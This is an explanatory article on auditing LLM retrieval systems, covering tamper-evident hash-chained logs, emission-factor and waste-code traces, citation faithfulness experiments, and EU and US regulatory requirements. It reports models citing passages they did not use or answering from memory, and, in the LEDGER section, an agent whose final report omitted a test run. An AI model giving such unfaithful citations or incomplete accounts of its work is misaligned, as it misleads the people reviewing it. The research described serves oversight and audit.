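The remedy is to rank candidates by how well they match the purchase, as Parakeet and Emission-GPT do, and to compare emissions only afterward. Tests should also report the direction of errors. One of Parakeet's measures is the mean absolute percentage error:

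MAPE = (100% / *n*) × Σ |correct factor − predicted factor| / correct factor

If the correct factor for lentils is 0.77, the error is 7.8 percent whether the tool picks 0.71 or 0.83, so a tool that always picks factors that are too low could score as well as one whose errors balance out. The reporting for Watershed's tool for modeling whole products is better because it includes the direction of the errors. Compared with 269 published product declarations, the tool's median signed error was −2 percent, and 48 percent of its estimates were too high.

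People can introduce the same bias by rerunning a tool until they like the answer. Ulissi and colleagues ran Watershed's matching tool ten times on each purchase. For poorly matched purchases, the most common answer came up 83 percent of the time, and the tool gave two different answers on average. A company with a climate target could keep the one with the lower emission factor. An auditor would notice only if the records included the discarded runs.

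### What companies have to document

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is the most widely used standard for corporate footprints. Companies that follow it must describe the sources and quality of their data, including emission factors, for each category of supply chain emissions, such as purchased goods. They do not have to publish a reason for the factor they chose for each purchase. The international standard ISO 14064-1 requires a company's report to identify its emission factors, give reasons for its calculation methods, explain any changes to them and describe the effect of uncertainty. Neither standard requires a retrieval trace, but one would give an outside verifier the evidence behind these general descriptions.

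Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company that discovers a significant error must recalculate the emissions of its base year, the year it measures progress against.

The EU's carbon border levy gives importers less choice of emission factors. Since January 2026, it has applied to imports of goods such as steel, aluminum, cement and fertilizer. Importers must declare either actual emissions checked by an accredited verifier or default values set by the European Commission. An LLM could help find the right default value, but importers can't replace it with a plausible factor from a commercial database. Until the end of the fourth year after the declaration was due, importers must keep records detailed enough for the authorities to check the calculation.

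Importers pay the levy by surrendering one certificate for each ton of emissions. An importer that surrenders too few faces a penalty of €100 per missing certificate, adjusted for inflation, and still has to surrender the missing certificates. If a wrong value left 1,000 tons uncounted, the penalty would be at least €100,000.

EU law on sustainability reporting comes closest to requiring companies to explain their choice of emission factors. The first set of reporting standards, adopted in 2023, required companies to disclose the factors they used, why they chose them and which calculation tools they relied on. Companies can meet this requirement with a general account of their method, without a trace for every purchase. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover, and the EU's advisers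 proposed shorter standards.

The companies still covered need limited assurance, in which an auditor looks for signs of material misstatement but does less testing than in a full financial audit. National law sets the penalties. The reporting company is responsible for its figures whichever tool chose the emission factors, so it needs access to the retrieval traces even if a vendor runs the software.

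## Logs that show whether they have been altered

Whoever runs the database that holds a retrieval trace can usually alter the trace. Suppose a drum of oil-based paint catches fire in a store for non-hazardous waste, and the trace shows that the search returned a safety data sheet with a flash point of 30°C and that nobody acted on it. An administrator could delete the record of that search result in seconds, and an inspector who later read the trace would see nothing unusual.

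*TrustChain-RAG* (Dzialo, 2026) draws on five years of running a system that processed more than 100 million words for a life sciences organization. In review meetings, people's first questions were about who had accessed what, which sources had contributed and whether an auditor would have a record to examine, never about accuracy scores. Standard RAG keeps no lasting record of access or sources. Where logs do exist, they usually sit in ordinary databases that administrators can edit.

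### A log shared by three departments

TrustChain-RAG, Dzialo's answer to the problem, runs on the organization's own machines and starts recording before anyone asks a question:

1. When somebody adds a document, the software checks that this person has the right to do so. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the document, its metadata and its access rules, and logs the hash with the person's identity, role and the time.
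2. When a new version arrives, the software links it to the old one as its replacement.
3. When a user asks a question, the software searches a knowledge graph built from the documents. It starts from the closest matches, follows edges up to three steps out, and checks at every step whether the user's role permits access.
4. A language model on local hardware writes the answer from what the search found.
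5. The software logs hashes of the retrieval and the answer, and puts the full text in encrypted local storage.

The log is a private blockchain kept on three computers, which each hold a copy and coordinate every new entry. IT operations, information security and compliance each run one of the computers, so if an administrator edits one copy, it no longer matches the other two.

The median response took 1,940 milliseconds, compared with 1,380 for ordinary RAG. The blockchain accounted for 120 milliseconds of the difference and the graph search for more than twice as much. The log held a complete record for 98 percent of 600 test questions. Eight records lacked metadata because the log was not fully running when staff first loaded the documents, and four more failed because of a timing fault between processes. Dzialo has since fixed both problems.

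Dzialo admits that the distributed trust is "theatrical" if one administrator controls all three computers, and considers signed append-only logs sufficient if an organization is not worried about insiders altering its records. A small workshop probably has one administrator at most, so three computers would add little protection. It would gain more from giving an outsider a fingerprint of its log.

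### A trace record for one drum

The usefulness of a secure log depends on what it records. Darapaneni and colleagues list the fields of a full trace for a generative AI system. The table below adapts them to a drum of leftover paint in a European workshop. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "Waste code for leftover white oil-based paint, about 200 kg?" |
| Time and user | December 1, 2026, 10:14; J. Novak, paint shop |
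| Model and prompt | Exact model version; prompt template 12 |
| Source collection | List of Waste in force on December 1, 2026; data sheets as of November 30 |
| Queries | "waste paint organic solvents"; "data sheet, product 4471" |
| Items returned | 08 01 11* (score 0.83); 08 01 12 (0.82); 08 01 13*, paint sludge (0.74); data sheet, version 3 (exact match) |
| Items passed to the model | 08 01 11*, 08 01 12 and the data sheet |
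| Answer | 08 01 11*, citing the flash point of 30°C |
| Reviewer's decision | Accepted at 10:31 by M. Lindqvist, who compared the product number on the drum with the data sheet |

The two mirror entries have almost the same score because their wording is almost the same. Without the data sheet, the model would have had little basis for choosing between them. The trace lists the items the search returned separately from those passed to the model because software can drop a document in between, and an auditor who saw only one list would not notice.

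Darapaneni and colleagues tried a simple rule for finding the cause of a wrong answer from such records. The rule attributed the error to retrieval if the retrieved passages lacked the information needed to answer, and to the model if the passages contained it and the answer contradicted them. On 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes, the rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to the model, and left 34 undecided, matching the known cause in 91 percent of cases. Real failures would be harder to sort, since another model has to estimate whether a passage contains the needed information.

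### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, which most of these systems use, produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash of the record before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula

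*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is record number *i* in a standard format and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins from a fixed value, *h*₀.

In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, each record contains only a waste code. Its hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the code, is divided by 997. The first record uses 1 as the previous hash.

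| Record | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08 01 12 | 31 × 1 + 80,112 = 80,143 | 383 |
| 2 | 08 01 11* | 31 × 383 + 80,111 = 91,984 | 260 |
| 3 | 08 01 12 | 31 × 260 + 80,112 = 88,172 | 436 |

Suppose an administrator now changes the second record to 08 01 12, so that a hazardous drum appears harmless. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 261 for that record, but the hash in the log is 260. If the administrator overwrites 260 with 261, the mismatch moves to the third record, whose hash should now be 467. The checking program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* likewise recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first record that doesn't match.

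The administrator's remaining option is to recalculate all the hashes after the edit. The log then contains 383, 261 and 467, and all the sums are correct. An auditor can detect the change only if someone outside the administrator's control has kept the old final hash, 436, a practice engineers call anchoring.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a hash-chained log for RAG by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting records, 500 times each. The software detected all 2,000 changes, which confirms that it works, although this result follows from the design. Nakrani notes that somebody who controls the storage could still recompute the whole chain. The test therefore doesn't cover the administrator in the toy example, who may be the most likely culprit.

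The best place for the anchor depends on who might later disagree. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) treats storage that nobody can overwrite as sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that already agree on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a public log. The paper recommends a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. A workshop could more simply email its latest hash to the regulator every Friday. This would stop the administrator from rewriting last month's records, though not the current week's.

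### Missing records and false ones

If the administrator deletes the third record in the toy log, the other two still form a valid chain. Shaw found that records can also be lost by accident without breaking the chain. Shaw tested a system that decides whether AI agents may use certain tools and stores each decision in a hash chain before replying. The system ran 70 times with crashes, freezes, full disks and other faults. Across 155,946 requests, no decision that the system had returned was missing from the log. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the system could reply before the record had reached the disk. In five runs with crashes, seven decisions disappeared, and every chain still passed its check.

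An anchor would not reliably catch such losses, because it is least likely to cover the newest records. Shaw's rule that the system gives no answer unless the record has been stored is safer.

Software can also fail to create a record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026, not the Zhao of CircuGraphRAG) argues that an auditor should test completeness against a record that the AI system does not write. One of its examples compares an AI agent's own log with the log of the mail server that delivers its emails. The workshop can compare its log with the waste carrier's receipts in the same way. If the carrier collected 40 drums and the log has 39 traces, either somebody labeled a drum without the system or its trace is missing.

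A false record is harder to catch. If the worker types "latex" for a drum of oil-based paint, the chain will preserve the mistake. Nakrani's design assumes honest recording, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that once an attacker controls the machine, their system cannot guarantee that new entries are true. A valid chain with an outside anchor proves only that nobody has changed the records since they were anchored. This is still useful, because people have the strongest motive to alter a record after something has gone wrong. Determining whether the logged items produced the answer takes experiments.

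### Which text of the law was in force

An auditor has to judge an old label by the rules in force when it was assigned. For example, a battery-waste code that was correct in October 2026 could be wrong in December, because the EU's new codes became mandatory in between.

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026) uses the term "diachronic blindness" for a system's failure to find the law as it stood on a given date. Its example is the question of whether Brazil's constitution protected a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added the right in 2000. A system that holds only the current text will answer yes. If the system holds both versions, vector search is still unreliable because they share most of their words and have nearly identical vectors. The software has to filter by date before it compares meanings.

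Filtering requires at least two dates: when the official system recorded a text, and when that text was in force. The second date may be later, as with the battery codes. Amending laws typically give only the new wording, so somebody has to apply every amendment in sequence to get the full text for a past date.

Court rulings can change how a provision works without changing its wording. For example, the Verlezza judgment of March 2019 settled how companies must choose between mirror entries in the List of Waste. A trace that contained the right edition of the list but not the judgment would omit part of the law.

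*ContextNest* applies hash chains to the source documents themselves. Each document has its own chain of versions, and each hash covers the content, version number, editor and time. Whenever somebody publishes a document, the system creates a checkpoint that lists the current version and hash of every document. The trace records which version the AI system read and which checkpoint was current at the time, so an auditor can later rebuild the whole collection as it was then.

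The checkpoint shows what the company's collection contained, which may differ from the law. If the company loaded the new battery codes two months late, the checkpoint would accurately preserve an outdated list, so the trace also needs the legal date of each text.

ContextNest tested how much old versions matter by adding outdated copies of six documents to a small collection and asking 30 questions on which the old and new versions disagreed. Selecting current documents by tag gave 29 correct answers. A keyword search gave 28 with the old copies included and 27 with them excluded. This fits poorly with the paper's argument, because the search without outdated text did worst. At least one error came from an old version, but others occurred because the search missed the right document. The test shows that old versions can cause errors but gives little evidence of how often they do.

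A second experiment gives a better reason to keep full traces. The team ran 50 questions 20 times each on 1,060 documents, retrieving three each time. Keyword search always returned the same documents for a given question, but vector search results varied for 40 of the 50 questions. The team measured the overlap between two result sets as the number of shared documents divided by the number of distinct documents across both. Two sets of three with two documents in common would score 2/4, or 0.5. Vector search averaged 0.61, and its lowest score was 0.21. The overlap would probably be higher in a stable system, because the team used a fast, imprecise search setting and rebuilt the index in a different order every five runs. But operators do rebuild indexes, and a replay after a rebuild may not retrieve what the model originally read.

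### What the large vendors provide

A company that rents its AI system has to add much of this protection itself. The September 2026 survey *Beyond Training* examined documentation that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by May. All four can link answers to sources. AWS and OpenAI return source addresses with retrieved material, Anthropic attaches citations to the generated text, and Google generates citations from its search tools. But none offers cryptographic proof of what a retrieval collection contained.

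The vendors already use the necessary techniques elsewhere. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning so that their servers can recognize it when a customer sends it back. AWS produces chained digests for its activity logs, and Bindschaedler and colleagues cite these digests as a parallel to their own design. Extending these techniques to retrieval collections looks more like a product decision than a research problem. Until a vendor does so, a customer can hash its documents before uploading them and compare each returned passage with its own copy.

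Customers also can't count on the vendor to keep the records long enough. The US waste rule requires at least three years, but OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. ContextNest can save copies of material fetched from live sources, but by default it deletes them after 30 days.

### Cost, trade secrets and personal data

Keeping and checking these logs takes little computing time. Nakrani's software needs about 22 microseconds per record and can check a chain of 100,000 records in 1.2 seconds. Agent Flight Recorder adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Anchoring 100,000 events on a public blockchain costs $2.30 if the operator anchors once every 100 events. At Parakeet's rate of 8,000 purchases a day, with one event per purchase, a year of anchoring would cost about $67.

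Waiting for each record to be saved to disk slows down each decision. In Shaw's system, this wait took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision, and one customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second on a laptop. That could constrain a busy network of AI agents, but 8,000 purchases a day is about one every eleven seconds, well within that rate. The staff time needed to set up and check the log is probably a larger burden than the delay.

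Trade secrets are a more serious objection, because a trace may reveal a paint recipe or a supplier's prices. Agent Flight Recorder keeps the sensitive contents outside the chain and encrypts each record with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't open the other records. This protection depends on cooperation, however, because the software derives these keys from one key for the whole batch, and a court that obtained the batch key could read everything in the batch.

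Storing only a hash of a document keeps its text out of the log, but the company must preserve the document somewhere else, since nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash. Hashing does not hide short entries such as six-digit codes, because a competitor could hash all million possible codes and look for a match. To prevent this, the software has to mix a secret random value into the entry before hashing it.

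The drum's trace names the worker and the reviewer, and EU data protection law requires companies to limit the personal data they keep, which conflicts directly with keeping a log permanently. Darapaneni and colleagues propose storing hashes in place of most content, keeping the full content only when somebody relied on the answer or reviewed it, and deleting that content earlier than the rest of the record. This would remove a lot from a general office chatbot's log but much less from a waste system's, because people rely on almost every answer it gives.

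*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, shows how to delete content without breaking the chain. The hashes are computed from fingerprints of the sensitive content, so the software can erase the encrypted content and keep the fingerprints. It never deletes a row, and it adds a record of each erasure to the chain.

Darapaneni and colleagues also warn about companies that log everything for debugging, keep it indefinitely and then have to hand it over in a lawsuit. A fixed deletion schedule reduces that risk if the company sets it in advance and it satisfies the legal retention periods. Because the chain records when each erasure happened, an investigator could tell whether the company followed its schedule or began deleting after the fire.

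## Experiments on whether the recorded evidence produced the answer

Even an unaltered trace proves only that a language model received a safety data sheet, not that the model used it. The model may have recalled the waste code from its training, or relied on only one of the retrieved items.

Researchers call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also helped to produce the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes this second property as "a genuine causal influence" on the claim. The same distinction applies to every item in a trace.

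A code recalled from memory can still be right, but whether the model used its memory or the retrieved list matters when the rules change. A model trained before the EU introduced its new battery-waste codes could recall an old code even when given the current list, and the trace would show only that it had received that list.

### Testing one waste code

The basic test of faithfulness is to remove or change a retrieved item, run the question again and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a system gives a drum of oil-based paint the code 08 01 11* and cites a flash point of 30°C from the data sheet. A tester could make three changes:

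| Change to the retrieved text | Answer on the second run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the data sheet | 08 01 11* | Unclear, because the model may know that such paint is usually flammable |
| Replace 08 01 11* with an invented code, 08 01 41* | 08 01 41* | The model copied the code from the retrieved list |
| The same | 08 01 11* | The model recalled the code from training |
| Raise the flash point to 75°C | 08 01 12, or a request for more data | The flash point mattered |
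| The same | 08 01 11* | Another hazard, or the model's memory, decided the answer |

Changing an item usually reveals more than removing it. If the data sheet is removed, a model that had used it may still reach the same answer from memory or from another document. Putting a false value in the sheet makes it conflict with the model's memory, so the answer indicates which one the model used. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared ten ways to identify answers that came from memory, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measures based on removing single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67 at best, depending on the model.

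The tester has to change the value everywhere it appears. A data sheet for flammable paint also has a hazard statement and a flame symbol, so a model could still read the hazard after the tester changed the number. Abbas and colleagues made a similar mistake at first. They replaced dates in the text of passages but not in titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics", so they counted some answers as coming from memory when the model could have read them in the title. After they fixed this, the rate of answers counted as memory fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent for one model.

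### How often models answer from memory

In their main experiment, Abbas and colleagues gave six open models 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages. When a number, typically a year, appeared in both the answer and the passages, they put a false number in the passages and asked again. In one case, the altered passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model still answered 1037, the true date, and cited two of those passages.

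The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 15.7 percent for Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Within the Qwen family, the share generally rose with size, reaching 13.3 percent at 14 billion parameters. These results may not hold for today's much larger models, but a company can run the same test on any model if it controls the retrieved text.

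The rates also depend on how plausible the false value is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6 percent of the time when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3 percent of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Some of these answers are reasonable, since a model should treat an absurd date as suspect. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but also gave the value from memory and flagged the source as apparently wrong. This behavior would be ideal for waste classification, because a reviewer needs to know when a data sheet looks wrong.

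Citations do not help a reader spot answers that a model gave from memory. For the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did not help either. Across 24 combinations of checker and model, the average score was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

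Abbas and colleagues argue that no such checker can work, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is convincing for ordinary use, where the documents are unaltered and there would be no contradiction to find. But it doesn't fully explain their result, because the altered passages in the experiment contradicted the answers from memory, and a checker that compared the numbers would have caught many of those answers.

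The best detectors compared the model's predictions with and without the retrieved text, and their scores averaged 0.79. They mostly measured whether the model could answer without the text, rather than whether it had used the text. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the answers without any passages, but in 191 of those cases it still followed the altered passages when given them.

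Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of its mistakes. If missing an answer from memory costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only if the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). With equal costs the threshold is 50 percent, and at best 45 percent of flags were correct. With the 100-to-1 ratio in the 1,000-drum example, the threshold would be about 1 percent. Even the smallest model answered from memory more often than that, so a company facing such costs should review every label and would not need a detector.

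### Citations that the model adds afterward

Some systems write the answer first and look for citations later. In the research interface described in *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the software calls the LLM again after it has answered to identify which parts of the retrieved text the answer referred to. This reply may be useful for finding a source, but the model generates it separately, so it does not record how the model produced the first answer.

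Models can do something similar within a single response. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by copying four words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asking the question again. In one example, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

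With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the citation moved in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. Other teams had trained three search agents from this model, rewarding correct answers regardless of whether the citations were faithful. These agents did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web-page questions.

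Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need a control. In one variant, they altered passages that the model was already citing for another sentence, so the citation rate before the change was 100 percent. The model cited the altered passages in 79 to 90 percent of cases, which would look alarming without that baseline.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for their main result. Once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this happened. The 9 to 15 percent therefore measures how easily citations can be moved, and the share of unfaithful citations in normal use may be lower. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported 12 to 57 percent, but Abbas and colleagues note that the top of that range came from a condition meant to provoke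 unfaithful citations.

*OmniTrace* (2026) is a method for tracing answers to text, audio and video sources. In a removal test on one model, hiding the parts of a document that *OmniTrace* had identified damaged the model's answers 1.7 times as much as hiding the same number of parts that the model had cited. Asking for citations also lowered the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3 to 55.3 percent, so operators should test a system with its citation instructions switched on.

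### Exact contributions from a graph

Some systems that search a knowledge graph pass the result through a graph neural network, which compresses the retrieved nodes and edges into vectors for the LLM. A typical network mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbors over several rounds, after which nobody can work out exactly how much each node contributed.

Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, replaced this network with one that adds up separate contributions. For node *j*, the contribution is

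*c*ⱼ = *f*(*x*ⱼ) × *w*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is the node's vector, *f* is a function the network learns, and *w*ⱼ is a weight that depends on the node's distance from the others in the subgraph. The network adds up the contributions and applies one final function to the total. If the nodes for "waste paint", "flash point" and 08 01 11* contributed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an auditor would know that the first supplied half of the total. These are the numbers the network actually used, so the auditor does not have to rely on an estimate.

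The team tested the design on STaRK-Prime, a set of questions about a biomedical knowledge graph, using Llama 3.1 8B to generate the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the first answer was right.

| Network | Search one step from the starting nodes | Search up to three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GAT (conventional) | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| GCN (conventional) | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| GIN (conventional) | 29.2 | 34.1 |
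| Ex-GraphRAG | 28.5 | 29.3 |
| Ex-GraphRAG, text cut to the 25 top-scoring nodes | 25.7 | 21.2 |

Using exact contributions reduced accuracy only slightly in the shorter search. In the longer search, Ex-GraphRAG was about as accurate as two of the alternatives but much less accurate than GIN, which can model interactions between nodes that a simple sum leaves out.

The contributions are exact only for the steps before the LLM. The LLM receives the whole subgraph as ordinary text as well as the compressed version, and the contributions do not show what it uses from that text or from its training. Cutting the text to the 25 highest-scoring nodes lowered the share of right answers in the longer search by 28 percent (last row of the table), so the LLM had needed nodes that scored close to zero.

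Kor Sade and colleagues attribute this to the links between nodes. In the one query they examined closely, three of about 200 nodes accounted for 60 percent of the total score, but many of the others connected the important nodes to each other. In a waste graph, such a node might link a product number to its data sheet. It contains nothing about hazards, but without it the flash point can't be matched to a particular drum. A company that shortened its traces by keeping only the high-scoring nodes would lose these links.

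### When repeated runs agree on the wrong answer

A common way to estimate confidence is to ask an LLM the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This fails if every run retrieves the same wrong material, a problem Julka (2026) calls retrieval-state lock-in in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*. In one example, an LLM was asked which pharaoh a temple at Abydos in Egypt honors. The right answer was Seti I, but the search went to Ramesses II, who has a neighboring temple. All five runs answered "Ramesses II", each with a coherent graph trace to support it.

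Julka ran experiments with OntoGraphRAG, a system that records the graph nodes, paths and passages behind each answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each question five times, across six test sets of 100 to 250 questions each. With OntoGraphRAG, 141 of 339 wrong answers (42 percent) were the same in all five runs. With ordinary vector search, the share was 59 percent of 280 wrong answers. Even with 20 runs, 68 percent of the vector search errors on one test set were still the same in every run.

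An audit can look for trouble at three levels:

| Level | Question | Result for the temple |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Do the five answers agree? | Yes, so no warning |
| Evidence | Do the retrieved passages contradict the answer? | Yes, so a warning |
| Retrieval | Does the graph connect the question to the answer? | Yes, so no warning |

At least one of the last two checks flagged 134 of the 141 unanimous errors, but these checks also flagged many correct answers. Julka tried a rule that accepted an answer only if it passed all three checks. The rule accepted only 86 of 1,117 answers, of which 91.9 percent were right, compared with 69.7 percent of all answers. Excluding the clinical test set, which Julka had used to tune the graph check, 31 of 38 accepted answers (81.6 percent) were right.

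This could still save a waste company some work, because reviewers could spend less time on the few labels that pass. They would need to review those labels, though, since an answer can pass every check and be wrong. For example, CircuGraphRAG falsely linked waste paint to the code for paint remover, and an answer based on that link would probably pass every check. Every run could retrieve the same link, the retrieved fact would support the answer, and the graph would connect waste paint to that code. Only a comparison with the official list would reveal the error.

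An empty search can also produce unanimous errors. In a stress test on two of the sets, Julka switched off OntoGraphRAG's backup search methods. Of the 178 unanimous errors that followed, 158 came after a search that found nothing usable, so the model gave the same wrong fallback answer five times. These errors are easy to identify if the trace records the empty search. However, in normal mode the system had not recorded the search route for 52 of the 141 unanimous errors, so nobody can tell how many of those followed an empty search.

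These checks test the quality of the retrieved material but don't test whether the model used it. Julka notes that even a supporting passage doesn't prove that the model followed the recorded path through the graph.

### Separate scores for answers, citations and influence

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) separately measures whether the answer is right, whether the citations match the sources that the benchmark lists as necessary, and whether removing a document changes the output. On 7,405 questions that required facts from more than one document, a small Qwen model got 53.53 percent of the answers right and scored 71.55 percent on citations. It often found the right documents and still gave the wrong answer. A waste classification system could make the same kind of error if it retrieved both paint codes and picked the wrong one.

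Only the third measurement tests faithfulness, and ProvenAI reports it for a single question. The researchers switched it off for the full test, where checking all ten retrieved documents would have taken about 11 runs per question, or more than 81,000 in total.

The one example asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly identified both as American and cited only the two correct documents. According to the removal test, however, only one of those two had much influence, and so did seven documents the model had not cited.

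This result is weaker than it looks because a document can seem influential when the model has only rephrased the same conclusion. ProvenAI's influence score is 0.8 times the change in wording plus 0.2 times the change in citations. The average score in the example was 0.97 out of 1. If that average covers all ten documents, each must have scored at least 0.65, including any that the system labeled as having little influence. A test for waste classification should compare the codes from the two runs and ignore the wording.

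### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent that classifies waste might read a data sheet, convert a laboratory result from dry to wet weight, look up a legal limit and then choose a code. A list of retrieved documents would not show whether it did the conversion correctly. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's messages, commands, results and files, and arranges them in a graph. A reviewer can start from the final claim and work backward along edges such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

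The demonstration covers two tasks that GPT-5.5 carried out in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first, the agent analyzed air-quality data. Its first script failed because an optional piece of software was missing, and a reviewer could follow the repair through to the final table and plot. In the second, the agent added a function to a programming library. The graph showed that the agent passed one round of tests, then added a safeguard for missing data and tested it separately, but the final report mentioned only one successful test run.

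Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the graph helps reviewers find more errors or work faster. They also warn against trusting all of the graph's layers equally. Ordinary software extracts the basic records, but an LLM decides how to group them and which edges to draw. A "supports" edge between a laboratory report and a waste code is therefore another model's interpretation. The reviewer can use the edge to find the report, but has to read the report to know whether it supports the code.

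### Whether an unfaithful trace is worth keeping

Some researchers think an unfaithful trace is worse than it looks because it falsely reassures readers. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the usual check, opening the cited passage, doesn't reveal the problem because the reader finds the expected words there. Julka uses the phrase "auditable wrongness" for errors that come with a complete set of nodes, paths and sources. Faizan and Alharthi worry that people will take a detailed trace as proof that the answer is right.

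A company that searches its traces for labels affected by a false edge, as in the toluene example, may find some that did not depend on that edge. Worse, the model may have learned the same mistake in training, in which case correcting the edge would not correct the answers.

The opposing view is that a correct label matters more than the model's reasoning, and that a trace helps people check the label. Paint with a flash point of 30°C is flammable however the model reached its answer, and an employee who has checked the data sheet can supply the support the US record rule requires. Julka similarly argues that the graph trace remains useful for inspection even on test sets where its score can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

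The second view is more persuasive for a label that someone reviews, as long as the reviewer works out the code from the sources instead of looking for words that match it. Working out the code is easiest when a single fact determines it, and harder for a "not hazardous" label or an emission factor.

Faithfulness matters more for labels that nobody reviews. A company that checks 50 drums and trusts the system with the next 5,000 assumes that the system will keep responding to the evidence when the paint, the data sheet or the law changes. A model that just recalls the usual code for oil-based paint could pass all 50 checks and then mislabel a drum that needs a different code.

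The company can test whether the model's answers depend on the retrieved facts by altering those facts in a separate copy of the system. A test fails if the answer doesn't reflect the altered fact. If the company runs 300 tests on a representative sample and none fail, the true failure rate is probably below 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The company would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model, because a new model may have memorized different facts.

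## US medical regulation: a right to review the basis, and a firm that did not check

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check the reasons for its recommendations. This software gives doctors, nurses and other professionals information or advice about a patient's care. Congress created the exemption in December 2016, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It sets a condition for developers but does not give clinicians a right to see the reasons. Software that fails the condition is a medical device and may need clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale.

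The clinician's review therefore replaces the regulator's. A company relies on a similar review when it lets an LLM propose waste codes and has an employee approve them, and in both cases the review fails as a safeguard if the person doesn't check.

### The four criteria

FDA explains its reading of the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from January. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed the text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four criteria:

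1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions or recommends options, without replacing the professional's judgment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

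The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyzes those readings is a device.

Under the third criterion, FDA expects software to offer options, but a classifier usually gives one answer. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of FDA's examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Waste codes are similar, since only one of two mirror entries can be right for a given drum.

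The exemption covers only software for licensed, registered or certified professionals. In its examples of software that qualifies, FDA assumes the reader has the time and training to understand the underlying guidelines or studies. An employee who approves waste codes in a paint shop may have neither, so a display that lets a chemist review a label might be useless to them.

### Could an LLM with a trace qualify?

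For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends four kinds of information. Developers may choose another approach if it also lets the professional review the basis.

| What FDA recommends showing | What a retrieval trace could supply |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Nothing, because this belongs in the product's labeling |
| The inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | The inputs that reached the model, but no instructions |
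| How the developer built and validated it, on what data and with what results | Nothing, because a trace covers only one answer |
| Facts about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | Most of this, if the trace records failed searches |

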